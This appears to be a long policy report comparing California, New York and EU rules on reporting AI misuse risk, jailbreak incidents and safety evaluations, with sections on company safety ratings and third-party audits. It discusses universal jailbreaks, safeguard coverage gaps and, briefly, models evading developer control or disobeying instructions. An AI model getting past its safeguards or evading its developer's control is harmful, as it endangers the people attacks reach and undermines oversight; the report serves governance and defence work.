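In California and New York, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This rule is useful because if a developer noted that it had removed a jailbreak success rate for public safety, readers would at least know that the figure exists, and a regulator could ask for it. Under the EU's Code, the regulator gets the full model report without having to ask, and only national security laws can justify removing anything from it.

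The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The EU's maximum, which The Next Web reported in August 2026, would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover. Only the attorney general can sue for California's penalty, and it applies only to large frontier developers, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A smaller company that trains a very large model must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

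### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Both states' laws are about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
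2. It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes much of the misuse that Anthropic has found. People chose the targets and approved important steps in the 2025 espionage campaign, and a person directed every step in several of the worst break-ins of 2026. A court might decide that a few quick approvals aren't meaningful oversight, but if a criminal closely directs the model throughout a cyberattack, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The EU's Code avoids this gap by listing large-scale hacking among the risks that every signatory must assess.

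The states' definition treats marginal risk more carefully. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would also give it, and the baseline for comparison doesn't shift as new models are released.

### How precisely developers must state the remaining risk

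When a large developer releases a new model in California, or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, and the law sets no unit or scale for the results. A company could report that its model crossed a threshold and that it added safeguards it judged adequate, without estimating the risk that remained. New York has the same rule for these summaries, but it requires developers to describe their safety frameworks "in detail", and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements.

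Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the summaries some force, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the missing classifiers on its contractors' platforms. If California challenged the report's risk rating, the company would presumably rely on this exemption, and it might have to explain why it was reasonable not to have checked the platforms.

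The EU's Code goes much further. Before release, a signatory must normally send the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report that:

- estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk
- compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large a safety margin the developer has left, and what would invalidate the argument
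- includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The developer must therefore state the misuse risk that remains after safeguards, though not necessarily in numbers. The Code accepts either a rating such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros. A signatory could satisfy this part with the kind of wording Anthropic uses in its risk reports. The AI Office could use the supporting evidence to question the rating, but the public would get only a high-level description, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

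The Code also limits how long a company can keep an evaluator's findings secret. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They can delay it longer if publishing would materially increase the risk, which might often apply to biological jailbreaks. It is unclear whether people in a company's bounty programme would count as independent evaluators. If they do, Anthropic would find it hard to justify a permanent ban on discussing jailbreaks it has already fixed.

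### An invented attack under the three regimes

Suppose a criminal group finds a universal jailbreak (here, one that works on at least three-quarters of harmful cyber requests) for a large developer's hosted model. In February 2027 the group uses it to shut down hospitals in California, New York and Germany, and two patients die. On 1 March the developer learns that the attackers used its model. Three versions of this hypothetical attack appear below. In the second and third, the estimated damage passes $1 billion on 15 March.

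| Who must receive a report | $300 million in damage | Over $1 billion, with the model acting unsupervised | Over $1 billion, with people directing every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No report required | By 30 March | Probably no report required |
| New York's new AI office | No report required | By 18 March | Probably no report required |
| European AI Office | By 3 or 6 March | By 3 or 6 March | By 3 or 6 March |

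In the first version, the developer doesn't have to report to either state, because two deaths and $300 million in damage are well below the thresholds for a catastrophe. In the second, the states' deadlines run from 15 March rather than 1 March, because the developer can't discover that a catastrophe has occurred until it has some idea of the damage. It would have to report sooner if it had good reason before then to believe the damage would pass $1 billion. Losses from a cyberattack can take weeks to estimate, so New York's 72-hour deadline may be less strict in practice than it looks.

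The EU's deadlines depend on the kind of harm and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The developer might argue that the hospitals' recovery made the disruption reversible, in which case it would have until 6 March. National authorities may also need a copy of the report.

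The first EU report would cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. A later one would have to explain the cause, including how the attackers got past the safeguards and what inputs they used. The developer would send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

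The public might learn very little from the required reports. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2028 as the due date for the one that would include this attack, and New York's first annual report is due the same day. Readers might learn that an incident had occurred, but not which company's model was involved. The AI Office would also treat its report as confidential, though the developer might have to publish a summary of any changes to its model report. The public would probably learn more from the hospitals, journalists or the developer itself than from any of these reports.

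There are good reasons to keep parts of an incident report secret. Publishing the exact jailbreak could help other attackers, and a company may be franker if its report stays confidential. But neither reason justifies withholding the developer's name, the type of harm or whether the developer has fixed the weakness, at least once a fix is in place.

If a trusted tester had found the same jailbreak before any criminal, the developer would not have had to report it to either state, even if it deserved the highest rating on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. But the EU's Code requires a developer to update its model report when it has reason to believe that its argument for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak could easily have that effect, so the AI Office might learn of the weakness before anyone exploited it.

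### Results before and after safeguards

The EU's requirement to compare risks resembles a proposal from FAR.AI. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model twice. The first test uses a version that refuses nothing, to measure what an attacker could do with unrestricted access. If no such version exists, the developer would have to make one. The second test uses the version customers get, with its safeguards in place.

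The invented example below shows why both results are necessary. Four models attempt the same set of dangerous tasks. The "before" figure is the share of tasks a model completes without safeguards, and the "after" figure is the share an attacker can get it to complete despite the safeguards.

| | Safeguards block 95% of successes | Safeguards block 20% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | Before: 5%. After: 0.25% | Before: 5%. After: 4% |
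| **Strong model** | Before: 80%. After: 4% | Before: 80%. After: 64% |

A developer that published only the "after" figures would report 4% for both the weak model with poor safeguards and the strong model with good ones. But if someone stole the weights or found a universal jailbreak, the weak model would complete only 5% of the tasks and the strong one 80%. The developer could reasonably consider publishing the weak model's weights, but it would need to guard the strong model's weights very carefully.

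The "before" figures alone are just as misleading. Both strong models score 80%, but attackers who have to get past the safeguards succeed sixteen times as often with one as with the other. A regulator that saw only these figures might block a well-protected service or approve a badly protected one.

Poor safeguards on a weak model also matter because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, the developer might use the same methods on its next model, which could be much more dangerous. Testing the safeguards now shows whether they need improvement while a failure would still do little harm.

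Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports in early 2025 and found that developers rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that seldom refused, but had not published matching results with safeguards. Google had reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5, and Meta had summed up its tests for weapons risks in a single vague sentence.

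A company might object that publishing a high "before" score would attract thieves to its model. Bowen and colleagues would let developers send sensitive details to approved government bodies and publish only whether a model had crossed a stated threshold. The objection also seems weaker now that leading developers announce when their models become dangerous, as OpenAI did when Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

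Both figures can be too low, because testers may miss some of a model's abilities and some jailbreaks. Neither is an estimate of residual risk, which also depends on the attackers.

The law has partly adopted the proposal. The second draft of the EU's Code required developers to compare risks with and without safeguards, and Bowen and colleagues hoped the EU would keep that requirement. The final Code kept a version of it, but developers report the comparison to the AI Office rather than the public. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't explicitly require developers to report either the risk with safeguards or the risk without them.

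### What a fuller report could contain

Developers could base better reports on the draft guidance on misuse risk from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST. They would estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, describe how the testers differed from real attackers, and state how much margin for error they had left. Readers would learn far more from this than from the word "low". The guidance isn't binding, but a state could adopt parts of it as a standard for the summaries that developers already have to publish.

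Researchers have also proposed a harmonised standard for reports on the internal use of models, which would let a developer prepare one report for all three regimes. Internal use creates a risk of misuse because employees, contractors and thieves may reach versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Both American laws require large developers to send regulators a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but don't specify how to measure them. A common format would make it easier to compare companies and spot omissions. METR (2025) has published a template for safety frameworks that marks which parts derive from the EU's Code or the AI Act.

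### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims.

So far the law has done better at the first part than the second. It has made publishing safety frameworks, which used to be voluntary, a legal duty, and Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring similar rules in New York and Illinois. But they conclude that California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover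 and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

These conclusions fit the text of the law, which sets a very high threshold for incidents and does not require audits. Several contributors to the study have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, though the study's call for more information hardly favours the companies.

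California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, so as of early December there is no official count. A count of zero could mean that the models caused no catastrophe, that developers failed to notice one, or that attackers did serious damage that didn't meet the definition. The state could reduce this uncertainty by also collecting reports of smaller attacks and severe jailbreaks.

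California may expand these duties. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on expanding incident reporting and on mandatory independent checks, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses notes that most California bills take effect the following January, so new duties could be a year or more away unless the legislature treats them as urgent.

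### The federal government's voluntary approach

The federal government has no comparable reporting law and has opposed the states' efforts to regulate leading AI models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A federal law could override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The federal approach relies on private access and voluntary promises. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice, citing the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models that month. Early access could let the government find a weakness before criminals can use it, but none of the three reporting regimes guarantees this. The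 Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model must withstand or what passing the tests means for the remaining risk.

In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

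## Ratings, audits and a developer's good name

No law yet requires developers to publish a figure for the misuse risk that remains after safeguards, so buyers and officials often judge a model by its developer's reputation. A developer known for taking safety seriously gets the benefit of the doubt. This is partly reasonable, but a company can deserve its good name and still release a model with weak safeguards.

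### From a careful company to a safe model

According to the argument from reputation, the company has acted carefully, so its processes are probably sound. The safeguards on this model therefore probably work, so little risk probably remains, even if a hostile operator runs the model.

| Inference | What would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Careful conduct means sound processes | Internal records, interviews with staff, a history of kept promises | The company is careful mainly where outsiders can see |
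| Sound processes mean working safeguards | Red-teaming that adapts to the released version, and proof that the safeguards run on every route into the model | A mistake switches a safeguard off, or nobody yet knows how to stop the attack |
| Working safeguards mean little remaining risk | Estimates of how many attackers there are, how long they persist and how much the model helps them | A few skilled attackers get through, or harmful requests look innocent |

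Good processes have failed to produce good safeguards at the two developers with the best reputations. OpenAI invited government experts to attack GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, and they found universal jailbreaks in every round. Anthropic had invested heavily in its biological classifiers, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

Small doubts about each step also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8³, or about 51%. The risk could still be low for another reason, such as the model being too weak to help anyone, but the company's reputation would be a poor reason to believe that. A direct test of the safeguards is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the company's character.

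### How two organisations rate developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index partly to put "reputational pressure" on companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts studied public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a voluntary survey. They graded each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

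The nonprofit SaferAI looks only at safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each score runs from 0% for a subject the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

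The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would total 54%. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so these are much easier to challenge than the Index's grades. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

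Five companies appear in both ratings:

| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, risk assessment | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, safeguards against misuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 21% | 10–30% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F (0.65) | D- | 16% | 10–30% |

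Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment but much lower in the Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google's framework relies more on discretionary wording. An earlier version of the framework listed the information Google would use to monitor a model after release, including attempts at misuse. The next version replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". Google may still monitor its models as before, but outsiders now have a less specific commitment to hold it to.

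A company can also score well for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI shared the top score, 75%, for committing to tell the public about risks. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results. They also cite evidence that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. The Index covers conduct as well as promises, and its reviewers gave xAI a D for information sharing.

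Even the best frameworks leave out how well safeguards have to work. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without one, a developer can keep every promise in its framework and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

### The same grade, different results

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the Index, which came out in July 2026. That same month, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer could not have learned of this difference from the grade or from SaferAI's score for misuse safeguards, which was 40% for all three companies.

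The grade and the jailbreak test measure different things. The risk assessment domain mainly measures how well a company looks for danger. The Index places OpenAI first in this domain because the company runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. A company can study a danger thoroughly and still protect its model badly. The letter grades are also coarse. On the Index's scale, a C+ seems to cover scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, a wider range than the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's overall scores.

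The ratings were also out of date for this purpose. The Index's reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The Index's overall scores match the jailbreak results better. Anthropic and OpenAI come first, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test. This is some evidence that careful companies build better safeguards, but four models are far too few to establish it. Because Anthropic and OpenAI tied in the jailbreak results, two of the 24 possible rankings of the four companies fit those results, so a random ranking would have had a one in twelve chance of fitting. Other differences between the companies could also explain the pattern, such as how much money they have and how recently they updated their safeguards. One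 new model can also change the order, as when a later Grok placed above Fable 5.1 on F5's leaderboard.

A better study would cover many models over several editions of the Index and check whether a company whose grade improves later releases a model that is harder to jailbreak. It would also need to separate the domains relevant to jailbreaking from the rest. For example, the Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, which may matter a lot but has little to do with whether a criminal can jailbreak Claude.

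The ratings are still useful because they cover things a jailbreak test can't measure, such as whether employees can safely report a problem and whether anybody inside the company has the power to stop a release. Those things affect how a company responds when its safeguards fail. For instance, the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of the company's executives. This finding is a useful warning about how Google might handle a dangerous jailbreak, though it doesn't show how many jailbreaks there are.

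### When good conduct is good evidence

Hospitals, banks and governments may pay more for a model from a developer they trust. A serious incident would put that income at risk by damaging the developer's reputation, which gives the developer a reason to prevent incidents but also to hide them.

Actions that cost a company money are much better evidence that it is careful than promises are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careful, and that 40% of careful developers but only 5% of careless ones would shelve a finished model that failed a safety test. Seeing a developer shelve such a model would then raise the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 89%. If 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a promise to shelve such a model, the promise raises the chance only to 54%, because most careless developers make it too.

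Some developers have sold or released less capable systems than they could have, in order to reduce misuse. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public and gave Fable 5 classifiers that it knew would annoy paying customers. Moonshot published a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was worse at hacking than one it had already trained.

Even a costly decision to delay or shelve a model needs careful interpretation. A company might delay a model because it performs poorly or computing power is short, then give safety as the reason. It might shelve a model for disobeying instructions, which would reveal little about defences against criminals. Shelving one model also doesn't make the next one safe. The decision is most informative if the developer explains which test the model failed and later publishes the replacement's result on the same test.

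Promises to pause have become weaker evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the Index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its change with unexplained edits by xAI and Google DeepMind. An explanation lets outsiders judge the reasons, but the company is still free to do what it promised not to do.

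### Why honest developers can look worse

A developer earns money by releasing models and also decides when they are safe enough to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that this can pressure safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model too early. They also describe adverse selection, in which responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims. If customers can't tell the difference, the less cautious developers have a market advantage.

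Admitting a jailbreak can also hurt a developer by bringing bad headlines, lawsuits or government action. Anthropic lost its best public model for two and a half weeks after Amazon told officials about one bypass. Other developers may have learned from this to fix jailbreaks quickly, but also to tell fewer people about them.

Honesty about failures can make a developer look careless. Imagine two developers whose safeguards each fail in ten serious ways in a year. One searches hard, finds and fixes eight of them, and publishes an account of each. The other finds two and publishes nothing. Anyone who counts published failures will prefer the second developer, even though it still has eight failures it doesn't know about. Anthropic could be misjudged in a similar way because it disclosed the gap in its contractors' classifiers.

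The Index offsets this somewhat by grading information sharing separately, and Anthropic's B+ there is its best grade. But a news story about a safety failure will probably reach more people than a good grade for transparency. Large customers could help by asking every developer the same questions, such as what share of traffic its classifiers cover and how many serious jailbreaks it found last year. If a developer refuses to answer, they should treat that as missing evidence rather than a clean record.

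### What an auditor could confirm

Outsiders could rely less on a company's honesty if someone independent checked its claims. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits in which outside experts would get secure access to a developer's private information, verify its claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several of the group work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea. The proposal mainly concerns closed models.

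It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with one system, with its classifiers on and off, and some internal documents | Obvious failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and real practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
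| 2. Moderate | Months of work, with samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and selectively reported results | Problems outside the samples, and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware, and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

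Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all leading developers and, soon, moderate assurance for the most advanced. They considered high assurance very difficult at the time, and very high assurance impossible. Cost should not be a serious obstacle to a moderate audit, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

Auditors might help most against misuse by checking that the safeguards run everywhere. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier system. A limited audit of the public version of Claude would probably have missed the contractors' platforms. A moderate audit would have found the gap only if the auditor had sampled those platforms.

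An auditor could also test specific claims, such as Anthropic's 99% figure for the repaired Fable 5 classifier. The auditor could repeat the company's test, then try variations of Amazon's technique on harder flaws. At the moderate level, the auditor would confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use, and could check internal records for whether staff followed the company's own rules before release.

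A good audit would make estimates of residual risk more reliable, but they would still be estimates. Even with full access, an auditor could not count undetected attacks or know how many criminals will try to misuse a model next year.

Auditors' access has to be secure for both them and the company. Auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, so that they can study model weights and jailbreaks without taking copies away. The company should not watch the tests or train its models on them. If it withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

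Auditors' independence may be harder to arrange than their access. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other fields, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees coming from one client. A firm that audited six AI developers for equal fees and had no other work would get about 17% from each, so specialist firms could easily exceed that level. The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, require waiting periods when people move between the two, and forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. At the high level, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

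An independent auditor must also be able to publish an unwelcome finding. All twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed from the public version, while its board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report.

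Six companies have promised the White House outside audits, which could be anything from a short review of documents to months of testing. Each company should therefore publish the scope of its audit, the level of assurance, who is paying for it and when the findings stop being valid. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically after an important change to a model or its safeguards. Under that rule, an audit of Fable 5 would not have covered Fable 5.1.
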